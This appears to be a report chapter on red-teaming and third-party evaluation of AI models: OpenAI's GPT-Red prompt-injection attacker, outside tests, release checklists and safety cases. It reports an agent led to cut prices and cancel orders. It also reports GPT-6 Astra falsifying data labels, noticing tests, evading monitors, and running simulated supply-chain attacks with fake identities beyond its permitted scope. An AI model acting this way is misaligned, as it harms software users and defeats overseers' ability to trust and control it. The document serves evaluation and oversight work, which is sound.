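According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which announced the attacker in July, the company finished training GPT-Red and then used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6, the product it wanted to protect. GPT-5.6 therefore took no part in the self-play and trained against a finished attacker, much as in the older method, although this attacker was stronger and more varied. OpenAI has some evidence that self-play helps. In a smaller experiment, defenders that faced a self-play attacker improved faster and became more robust than defenders that faced an attacker without such training.

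OpenAI measured how often each attack in a set from GPT-Red succeeded against a defending model, then included the weaker half in GPT-5.6's training and kept the stronger half for evaluation. This split shows whether GPT-5.6 learned to resist harder attacks than those it trained on, while a random split would have shown only whether it could resist similar ones. But GPT-Red wrote both halves, so they may share patterns that another attacker's attacks wouldn't have. OpenAI therefore also held out one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of coding agents.

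GPT-Red is a capable attacker. In OpenAI's copy of Gray Swan's human injection challenge, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The human contestants had 13 anonymous models to attack, so they might have done better if they had concentrated on one. GPT-Red also beat a system OpenAI hadn't built, an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut a price to 50 cents, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

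GPT-5.6 resisted GPT-Red much better than earlier models had. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded in a held-out exercise using the challenge's scenarios. GPT-5.6's success rate as a defender ranged from just over 50% to 89% on the held-out attacks, tasks and areas. None of the human contestants' old attacks counted as successful after a person corrected one scoring error.

The 4% and the 50% are compatible because they measure different things. The 4% is a share of all the attempts GPT-Red made, including its failures. The 50% comes from the hardest of several held-out sets, and OpenAI chose the attacks in those sets because they had worked before. Some test items also had errors or ambiguities that could keep any model below 100%. Even so, a defender that fails almost half the time on a set of strong attacks needs other safeguards too.

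### Results from other attackers

OpenAI made the attacker, the defender and the tests, which is normal for development work. It sensibly checked that later versions of the attacker could still beat earlier defenders, so any fall in the attacker's success rate was unlikely to be due to lost skills. It also checked GPT-5.6 for over-refusal and lost ability, and reports that neither explained the improvement.

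These checks can't reveal attacks that GPT-Red never generates. For illustration, suppose an attacking model uses eight families of attack but hasn't discovered a ninth, and all nine succeed 40% of the time. Training might cut the success rate of the eight to 1% and leave the ninth at 40%. The developer would measure a fortyfold improvement, but an outsider using the ninth family would succeed as often as before. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

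GPT-5.6 also had an advantage because it trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red did not then train against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could revise its drafts during the tests, but it relied on skills it had learned against older models. Outside attackers, by contrast, can study a product for as long as it is on sale. OpenAI has continued the contest since then and tested GPT-6 Astra in September with its latest internal attackers.

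The improvement doesn't seem to have spread far beyond prompt injection. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, attacks over several messages and attacks through images. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, did about as well as GPT-5.5 when OpenAI tested it against jailbreaks that adapt over a conversation. OpenAI treats that test as a rough guide because it is still changing the method.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 provides a useful outside comparison from a test that Gray Swan built with AISI, CAISI and several AI developers. The test used 1,130 attacks that people wrote for 28 new scenarios. The table lists the test's results beside OpenAI's own figures for injections hidden in outside material, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports.

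| Version of GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red's success per attempt | Success within 15 attempts, outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The two tests found fairly similar success rates for single attempts against Sol, with the outside test putting the figure at 3.1%. But the three versions ranked in opposite orders. Perhaps OpenAI's test mainly measured how well each version had learned to recognise GPT-Red's attacks, while the outside test depended more on general resistance. OpenAI's exercise also showed steady gains from one model to the next, whereas in the outside test GPT-5.5 scored 20.8%, almost the same as Sol.

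Earlier versions of GPT-Red had already helped to train GPT-5.5, so this doesn't show that training with GPT-Red achieved nothing. The outside test also has weaknesses. Anthropic, which ran it, is a competitor, and its own model ranked first. It tested the OpenAI models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards, although those would have made the models look better. It also used a fixed list of attacks, and Anthropic warns that such lists can give a false sense of security. Still, some of the new attacks succeeded against Sol, which had stopped every attack from the earlier human challenge.

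In the held-out exercise where fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 without the safeguards a product adds around the model. Wallace and colleagues point out that this makes attacks look more successful than they would be in practice. A buyer would still need a test of the full product.

An independent check would need attackers that OpenAI had not trained, including people and models from outside the company. They should choose their own scenarios, be able to adapt to the final product, and have the same budget for attacking the old model and the new one. Someone other than the developer should judge the results, and the testers should check both models for over-refusal.

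To find out how much GPT-Red contributed, the testers would also need two copies of a model that differ only in whether they were trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and only OpenAI could supply those. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal because a stolen or published copy would help real attackers. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which describes another attacker and defender trained against each other, likewise recommends keeping trained attackers in controlled settings. Outsiders therefore can't repeat OpenAI's main experiments, but OpenAI could let a few of them run GPT-Red on its premises.

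## Bringing in third parties

An outside test of GPT-5.6 reversed OpenAI's ranking of the model's three versions. Outsiders can correct a developer in this way only if they choose their own tests, have enough access to run them, and are free to publish what they find.

### Staff, contractors and independent evaluators

People in the field call a developer's own staff the first party, its contractors the second party and independent evaluators the third party. Staff know the system best and can test it at any time, but their employer wants to release it. Contractors bring skills that the developer lacks, but the developer writes their brief, pays them and usually keeps the results. Independent evaluators choose their own methods and can reach conclusions that the developer dislikes.

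Companies use the term "third party" loosely. OpenAI lists three kinds of third-party work: independent evaluations of dangerous capabilities, reviews of its testing methods, and probing by experts whose comments OpenAI uses in its own assessment. These experts are closer to contractors than to independent evaluators if OpenAI sets their tasks and keeps their answers.

One organisation can also play both roles. Irregular supplied the test environment in which Anthropic's models reached the internet, and it published its own results for a newer OpenAI model in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It therefore makes more sense to judge the independence of each piece of work than that of the organisation. A good test is whether the evaluator could have published an embarrassing result without the developer's permission.

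The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of large AI developers, says third parties can confirm a company's safety claims, add an independent method and supply extra expertise. A developer that only needs the expertise can hire a contractor, but one that wants customers or regulators to believe its claims needs an assessor whose findings it can't control.

### Five ways to involve outsiders

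The table shows common arrangements. Any contract can change them, especially the terms on payment and publication.

| | Access | Duration | Who pays | Who may publish | What it can find that insiders miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted experts | Whatever the contract grants, often including unreleased versions | Days to months | The developer | Usually the developer | Whether a harmful answer would work in practice |
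| Bounties and competitions | Usually what a customer has | Weeks, or open-ended | The developer or a sponsor, often per success | Depends on the rules; participants often have to wait for a fix | Attacks from people nobody would have thought to hire |
| Government institutes | Often unreleased versions, with safeguards on or off | Weeks before a release, or repeated rounds over months | Taxpayers | The institute, within its agreement with the developer | Threats known from intelligence work; patterns across several companies |
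| Non-profit evaluators | Often a test version reached over the internet | Days to weeks | Donors, sometimes with help from developers | The evaluator, within its agreement with the developer | Problems that the company has little commercial reason to look for |
| Embedded assessors | Internal systems, staff and documents | Six days and three weeks in the first two cases | No settled practice | The evaluator, after the developer has removed secrets | Gaps between a company's written rules and what its staff and systems do |

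These arrangements work best in combination. A competition with several thousand contestants will produce a wider variety of attacks than one embedded assessor can, including some that a government institute would probably not think of. But the assessor can check whether anyone at the company reads the alerts, which a competition can't show.

Most organisations have fewer choices. A government institute is unlikely to be interested in the hypothetical clinic with the booking agent. The clinic could instead hire a testing firm for two weeks, let the firm choose half of the attacks, and promise in advance to give a patients' group the firm's unedited summary. The firm would still be a contractor, but the clinic could no longer hide the firm's findings.

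Outsiders' tests can also cause harm, as AISI's did in July, so a developer should check their containment first.

### Reports from people nobody hired

Customers and unpaid researchers also find flaws, but many developers make it hard for them to help. In its summary of a study of seven developers' policies, Stanford HAI, a university research institute, says that AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms of service or by suspending researchers who report flaws. The institute wants policymakers to create a safe harbour that protects people who test a system in good faith.

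*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) says that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several, which leaves the others exposed. The paper proposes a standard report form, legal wording that developers can adopt to protect researchers, rewards for reporting flaws, and a centre that passes each report to everyone affected.

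*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. The researchers also consulted 49 experts and found that people who report flaws want short forms, while the companies receiving the reports want details. For example, a report that "Claude" gave a dangerous answer is hard to act on if it leaves out the version, mode and product.

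Their own tool, FLARE-AI, has six required fields and asks further questions depending on the answers. The reporter can then send the result to several developers and databases at once. This saves work but also gives more people a working attack, so reporters should send the full method only to the companies that have to fix the flaw.

Evidence of some flaws is illegal to possess or send, yet only one of the 12 systems had guidance on reports involving child sexual abuse material. Before release, a developer should publish such guidance, a single address for reports, and a promise not to punish people who test within stated limits.

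### What each kind of access can show

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. A successful attack is most alarming when the evaluator had no more access than a customer, because any customer could repeat it. But failed attacks are less reassuring under these limits than when the evaluator had full access, full information and plenty of time.

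An evaluator who can only send text and read the replies can prove that a product has a weakness, but can conclude little about a product that withstands a week of attacks. The evaluator also won't know which safeguard stopped an attack, whether the company noticed it, or whether the model detected it was being tested.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, ran into the last problem when it tested GPT-6 Astra for deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator who saw only the labels would have reported a roughly 200-fold improvement. But Apollo could read Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing. Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the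 low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

Apollo couldn't see Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of testing with that of the older GPT-5.5, which mentioned being tested in 28% of samples at the same high setting. Readers therefore can't tell whether Sol was also less aware of testing than Astra. OpenAI could have settled this by giving Apollo access to Sol's reasoning.

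With a helpful-only version, an evaluator learns more from a failure than from a success. If the model succeeds at a dangerous task, the evaluator still has to find out whether a customer could get the same help.

Tests with the safeguards switched off have a similar limit. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on a practice company network whose designers had not planted any way in. AISI announced that both Astra models solved the network, but it had disabled their safeguards against hacking and warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use. Irregular had found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings may be right, since the evaluators used different targets, but a reader of only one report would get a misleading idea of what the model can do.

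Internal documents can show things that no test of the model will reveal, for example that a company's monitor covers only half of its agents, or that nobody opened its alerts in August. But a document mostly shows what its author believed or intended, and the developer may choose which ones to hand over. Evaluators should be able to request other documents, interview the people who wrote them, and compare the documents with the logs.

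An evaluator's report should state which version and safeguards the evaluator tested, whether the evaluator could read the model's reasoning, how long the work took, and which access requests the developer refused.

### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

In AISI's July incident, its agents tried to plant malicious code in a real public software project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they already trust. AISI then built a simulation of the situation and used it to test GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release on 3 September.

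In each run of AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra was given a difficult hacking exercise. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. AISI asked the model only to complete the exercise. Language models simulated everything Astra did, so it could not reach a real system. AISI had OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off because they might have blocked the behaviour AISI wanted to count.

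Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on a project outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 never did, although AISI tested GPT-5.5 less. In a typical run, Astra chose an outside project, wrote malicious code for it and created fake identities to submit the code for review. Sometimes it first submitted harmless improvements to build trust, or posted supportive comments from other fake accounts. In some runs it argued against security reviews that had correctly identified the danger.

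Astra often asked for permission before attacking. The only reply it received was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as permission, even after noting that no human had written the message. Because the reply was so vague, there is some room for argument about what Astra thought it was allowed to do. A useful follow-up would be to answer "no" and see whether it stops.

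Clearer instructions greatly reduced attacks. In the ten scenarios that most often led to attacks, AISI told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, and completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. With so few runs, the attack rate in those scenarios under the clearer instructions could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%.

The system card gives different figures for what seems to be the same behaviour. It reports 60 cases in 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and 2 in 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The card came out 25 days before AISI's report, and the two documents may use different scenarios or count different actions. Anyone quoting either rate should say which document it comes from.

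The main doubt about the result is whether Astra would do the same outside a simulation. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in them. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nothing was real, the test would be much weaker evidence of danger. If Astra is better than Sol at recognising simulations, that could also explain part of the gap between them. But models from other companies have attacked real systems after wrongly concluding that they were simulated. AISI was running further experiments on this question when OpenAI published the card.

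OpenAI's own test gave the opposite ranking. *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch announcement, describes a new test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results could be correct, since a model may have learned to stay within its limits in one kind of situation but not another. But customers who read only the announcement would have thought the problem was solved. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

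OpenAI gave AISI early access, switched off the filters for the test, and included a summary of AISI's findings in the card. It also released Astra with new protections, the most relevant of which monitors the model for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools. OpenAI says its internal use of Astra shaped the launch safeguards, so they are better described as general protections than as a response to AISI's finding. OpenAI may also have made a change specific to that finding without announcing it.

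AISI tested the model without its filters, so the result doesn't show whether these protections would stop a supply-chain attack. Repeating the scenarios on the finished product would test that. The monitoring needs a separate outside test, because OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when told to.

AISI also looked for sabotage of AI safety research in a simulated company and found none. Evaluators should report a good result like this as carefully as the supply-chain attacks, which can easily overshadow it, and should note that AISI tested only a narrow range of behaviour.

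### Do developers act on the findings?

An evaluation makes a product safer only if someone acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, looks for public evidence that anyone did. (The Belfer Center is a policy research centre at Harvard.) Its researchers narrowed the evidence in four steps:

1. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models.
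2. They kept 211 findings that were adverse, rested on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible hazard according to developers' own safety frameworks.
3. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set beforehand.
4. For each of the 179, they looked for a "specific and proportionate" public response from the company.

The researchers counted a response only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to document the measure publicly and say that it was responding to the finding. The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

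This is a demanding definition. OpenAI's response to the ChatGPT Agent flaws seems to meet it, because the company described the repair in a post that credited CAISI. If OpenAI had made the same repair without announcing it, the finding would have counted as having no response.

Companies have several reasons not to announce repairs. A detailed announcement can help attackers who are still using an older version. Training the next model may remove the weakness by accident. Staff may have found the same problem themselves and see no reason to credit an outsider. Evaluators and companies may also have agreed to keep the details confidential.

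The 86% is therefore the share of findings with no proportionate response that the public can see, and companies could have acted on anywhere from 14% to 100% of the findings. If they quietly dealt with half of the 154, for example, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%. The count could also err in the other direction, because a company can announce a repair that doesn't work. Another team might have reached a somewhat different count, since deciding whether a response is "proportionate" takes judgement.

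Still, a buyer can't rely on a repair that nobody outside the company can see. The researchers also found little evidence of government action. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action. The researchers suggest borrowing formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up from industries such as food, drugs and finance.

AISI's report on Astra came out after the study's cut-off. Judging by the measures described above, its findings would probably have been among those that received no specific public response, even though OpenAI published the bad news itself.

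### Evaluators inside the company

Testing a model from outside can't show how its developer uses it internally. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators have access similar to an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices. Regulators have long placed inspectors inside nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. Charnock and colleagues describe the first two embedded assessments of AI developers, both in 2026.

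In March, one person from METR spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This was a trial, though, and one person could examine only a small part of Anthropic's internal use of AI.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating how the break-in came about. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant data from OpenAI's infrastructure. The incident was so large that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

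The two assessments show that a company can give outside evaluators access, and the one at Anthropic found problems before they had caused any known harm. They don't show that a developer's internal safeguards are adequate, because the evaluators saw too little and had too little time.

Chief executives have since promised more. Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to an ongoing arrangement with embedded evaluators. Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators access like that of employees. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. A promise of access does not settle what the evaluators may examine or what happens if they find something serious. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure the results are useful, and Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions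 whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

Charnock and colleagues propose a standard for judging the promises. They want assessments to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of the models themselves. Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer should give a reason whenever it refuses a request. The assessments should run continuously and produce a detailed public report at least every three months. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the paper, also worked on the Belfer Center study, so the two are not wholly independent arguments for outside oversight.

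Continuous assessment makes sense because internal systems change quickly, and evaluators who visit in March learn little about a monitor installed in June. But evaluators who stay for years may come to share the staff's blind spots, so it would help to replace some of them each year.

### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", with some exceptions. It also calls for those evaluators to have "appropriate" access but, as *Expanding External Access* points out, doesn't specify what this means. A signatory could take it to mean a few days of sending text to the model, while an evaluator might expect a helpful-only version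 and the internal test results.

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. They must also hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with that part of the law. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the audits start in 2028.

A developer might pass a compliance audit by following its own rules and running every test it promised in its framework, even if the tests were poor and its model has a dangerous weakness that an evaluator could find. A developer that has passed an audit in Illinois will therefore still need somebody to attack its model, and a buyer should ask to see the results of both the audit and the evaluation.

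### Objections and replies

Developers worry that outsiders will leak trade secrets, working attacks or the model itself. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts and drew up a matrix of the risks of each kind of access and ways to reduce them. Working on site can be safer than remote access because sensitive material stays on the developer's machines, but evaluators in an office also see and overhear things unrelated to their work. Companies can vet them, supervise them, limit what they take away, and bar them from joining a competitor for a time. These precautions address most of the security concerns but not a company's fear of embarrassment, which is a poor reason to keep evaluators out.

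Outside testing also takes staff time. Engineers have to set up accounts, explain the system and answer questions, often in the busiest weeks before a release. Standard contracts and a single contact person reduce this work. A small company can limit outside testing to the failures that would hurt people most. The clinic, for example, might pay outsiders to test whether strangers can see patients' appointments, and have its own staff check the tone of the agent's emails.

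Delay is a harder problem, because evaluators who arrive a few days before release will either hold it up or rush their work. Apollo had only three days. Developers can let evaluators start on earlier versions and repeat only their main tests on the final one. The evaluators may then miss a problem that appeared late in training, so the schedule should leave at least a week to investigate surprises and change the release plans if necessary.

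The most serious objection is that evaluators depend on developers for access and future invitations, and sometimes for money. An evaluator who writes a harsh report might lose the next contract to a competitor. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that there are many questions about the field's independence and the state of its science. Evaluators can reduce the pressure by taking money from several sources and publishing their contract terms. Government institutes don't need developers' money, but they still need their cooperation. The European Code and the Illinois law don't fully solve the problem, because the developer still arranges the evaluation or hires the auditor. Evaluators would be better protected if someone other than the developer chose them and they had a legal right of access.

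Outside testing can also give a product more credibility than it deserves. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes such evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. This is reasonable if the developer still has to support those claims itself, but not if everyone assumes a model is safe until outside testers, who may have only three days and partial access, prove otherwise. Evaluators should insist that any public mention of their work state its limits, as OpenAI's card did for Apollo, and should keep the right to correct a company that exaggerates.

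### Terms to settle in a contract

The table shows terms for an outside test of the email assistant. The company, the evaluator and all the figures are invented. Several terms follow Charnock and colleagues' recommendations for embedded assessments.

| Term | What to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the evaluator will test, and who can add to it | Attacks by outsiders who send emails; the evaluator may spend a fifth of its time on anything else that looks dangerous |
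| Access | Versions, safeguards, logs, documents and staff | The release candidate with every safeguard on, then with the filters off; filter scores and alert logs; two interviews with the monitoring staff. The company gives written reasons for any refusal |
| Publication | Who publishes, what and when | The evaluator publishes its report within 30 days of release, whatever the result; the company may publish a reply |
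| Redaction | What the company may remove, and how readers will know | Only working attacks, personal data and trade secrets, within ten working days. The report marks each removal and says whether it affects a conclusion |
| Escalation | Who hears about a serious finding, and what happens if nobody acts | The release owner hears the same day; the board hears if there is no written decision within five days |
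| Retest | Who checks the repairs, and with which attacks | The evaluator repeats its successful attacks and adds new ones. If the company releases the product first, the report says so |

The two sides should sign these terms before the first test, while neither knows whether the results will be embarrassing. The ten-day limit on redactions is meant to keep a company from delaying an unwelcome report indefinitely by never finishing its review. If the company misses the deadline, the evaluator should be free to publish, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Payment should be due when the evaluator delivers the report, regardless of its findings or whether the product is released.

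## The release decision: what a readiness checklist can and cannot establish

After the red team, the blue team and any outsiders have reported, someone has to decide whether to release the system. Many organisations use a readiness checklist, a list of conditions that people must confirm with evidence before release. A checklist is good for catching steps that busy people forget, such as retesting a repair. It is much less useful for showing that a system is safe, because a system can meet every condition and still fail in a way the list doesn't cover.

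### Three published gates

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) includes a step in which an organisation determines whether a system achieves its purpose and should be deployed. Another step calls for evidence that the system is safe and can fail safely, and that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance. NIST leaves each organisation to set its own tolerance and warns readers not to treat its list of actions as a checklist.

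Canada's government requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support decisions about people. Officials answer a questionnaire, and the score places the system at one of four levels, with stricter conditions at the higher ones. A department that scores at least 80% on the questions about precautions may deduct 15% from its impact score. A system with an impact score of 80% would then drop from the top level to the one below and no longer need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The precautions may well justify the lower level, but officials get the deduction for describing them and don't have to show that they would stop an attack.

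Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs such safeguards during development.

| | NIST | Canada | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Any AI system; voluntary | Federal systems that make or support decisions about people | OpenAI's own models |
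| Strictness depends on | The organisation's own risk tolerance | A score from a questionnaire | What the model can do |
| Main evidence | Tests and documents that the organisation chooses | Officials' answers, with outside review at higher levels | Capability tests and tests of safeguards |
| Who decides | Whoever the organisation appoints | Senior officials or ministers at the higher levels | Company leaders, after advice from an internal safety group; a board committee oversees them |
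| Hardest question left open | How much risk is too much | Whether the precautions work | What counts as "sufficiently" minimised |

The email assistant might pass all three without anyone attacking it. NIST's framework leaves the choice of tests to the company, Canada's assessment covers government decisions, and the assistant probably can't do anything dangerous enough to reach OpenAI's thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that most AI risk standards were written for narrow systems, before general-purpose models existed.

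OpenAI's gate faced its hardest test so far in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. The company believed that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. As part of its evidence for release, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky.

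The improvement is large, but 8.5% of those requests still got past the model's own refusals, leaving them to the other safeguards. Whether that is "sufficient" depends on how often those safeguards stop them and how much harm the rest could do. Reasonable people could reach opposite decisions from the same figures. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI called its rules outdated and began rewriting them.

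### A checklist for one release

The list below suits a product such as the email assistant. Each item needs a pass mark, which belongs in the test plan.

| Item | Evidence needed | What a tick establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model approved | A signed document naming the attackers, their access and the harms, and listing those left out | The people in charge agreed on what to test | Attackers and harms that nobody thought of |
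| Tested version matches the release | Matching version records for the model, filters, instructions and permissions | The results apply to the product that customers get | Any later change |
| Severe findings closed and retested | For each finding, the repair, the success rate before and after, and a retest by someone who didn't make the repair | The known attacks work far less often, or not at all | Variations, and faults that the repair introduced |
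| Held-out attacks run | Attacks sealed before the repairs began, with results for each family | The repairs work on attacks the defenders hadn't seen | Attackers who adapt to the finished product |
| Ordinary use checked | The over-refusal rate on real or realistic traffic | Most legitimate users can still do what they came for | Kinds of users missing from the sample |
| Worst case limited | A trial in which a hostile script takes the model's place, with the same permissions | How much damage a hijacked model could do in the tested set-up | Routes through connected services that nobody traced |
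| Detection rehearsed | Attacks planted at random hours, including those that staff missed | Staff notice this kind of attack within a known time | Quieter attacks, and the same staff six months later |
| Rollback tested | A timed return to the previous version under a realistic load | Staff can withdraw the release within a known time | Harm done before then, and whether anyone will give the order |
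| Outside report answered | A written reply to every finding, with a repair or a reason for accepting the risk | Someone read each finding and made a decision | Whether the reply is adequate, and what the outsiders couldn't examine |
| One person accountable | A name, written authority to refuse, a signed decision and any objections | Nobody can later say that someone else decided | Whether that person can really afford to say no |
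| Expiry set | A date, and a list of changes that cancel the approval | The approval won't last indefinitely by default | Dangers that arrive before the date |

The easiest way to misuse such a list is to tick an item just because an activity took place. "Held-out attacks run" would be true even if half the attacks succeeded. If all 300 failed, the true success rate could still be about 1%. The list should therefore record the numerical result beside each tick. It should also allow "not known" as an answer, because people who can answer only yes or no will tend to say yes when they are unsure.

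"Closed" also needs a definition. Engineers may use it for a finding they have fixed, one they couldn't reproduce, or one that a manager has decided to accept. The person signing the release should see a separate count for each.

Even careful ticks are sometimes wrong. If each of the 11 is correct 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all are correct is only about 57%. The control team can improve the odds by asking to see the evidence for two or three items picked at random, because people take more care over a tick when they may have to defend it.

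The threat model deserves the closest inspection because most of the other items depend on it. Ziosi and colleagues say that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A team that never considered calendar invitations could honestly tick every other item and still release a product that anyone can hijack by sending one.

### Evidence from operating theatres

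Surgery offers some of the best evidence on whether checklists work. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which staff go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards at eight hospitals around the world. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11% to 7%.

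Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted a checklist, covering more than 200,000 operations. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Either change could easily have been due to chance. The data are compatible with a reduction of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but not with anything close to the near-halving at the eight hospitals.

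Part of the difference is probably that the eight hospitals had more room to improve. Their death rate was about twice as high to begin with, and the fall in deaths was clearest at the four sites in poorer countries. The 2009 study also had no comparison group, and staff who knew researchers were watching may have taken more care in general.

The way hospitals introduced the list may matter more. In the eight-hospital study, local teams trained the staff and gave them feedback, and the share of patients who received all six basic precautions the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but a hospital can report almost 100% use by ticking the boxes without doing the checks. Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studied medical errors, argued in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014) that Ontario got its result most likely because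 staff weren't really using the list.

A randomised trial supports the more hopeful view. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. So a checklist can help a great deal when people carry out its steps, but just requiring one may achieve very little.

It is less clear how much of this applies to AI. Surgical teams repeat similar operations thousands of times, and many items on their checklists are precautions known to work, such as giving antibiotics before the first cut. A company might release a major model a few times a year, each one different from the last, so a study like Ontario's would be almost impossible. The lesson about box-ticking seems to apply, since it concerns how people handle paperwork, but the figures for lives saved are not a safe guide to AI releases.

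### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes three kinds of argument that developers typically use. They argue that the model isn't capable of causing harm (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if it were (control), or that it is unlikely to try (alignment).

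In a checklist, each item stands alone. In a safety case, the writer has to show how the items combine to support a conclusion, and this can expose a gap that the ticks conceal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the email assistant's makers claim that no single attacker could harm more than 100 users. They argue that:

1. An attacker can send at most 500 emails an hour, because the mail server enforces this.
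2. At most 2% of those emails succeed, according to the red team's tests.
3. Staff notice an attack and switch the feature off within five hours, according to the rehearsals.
4. The attacker therefore harms at most 500 × 0.02 × 5 = 50 people.

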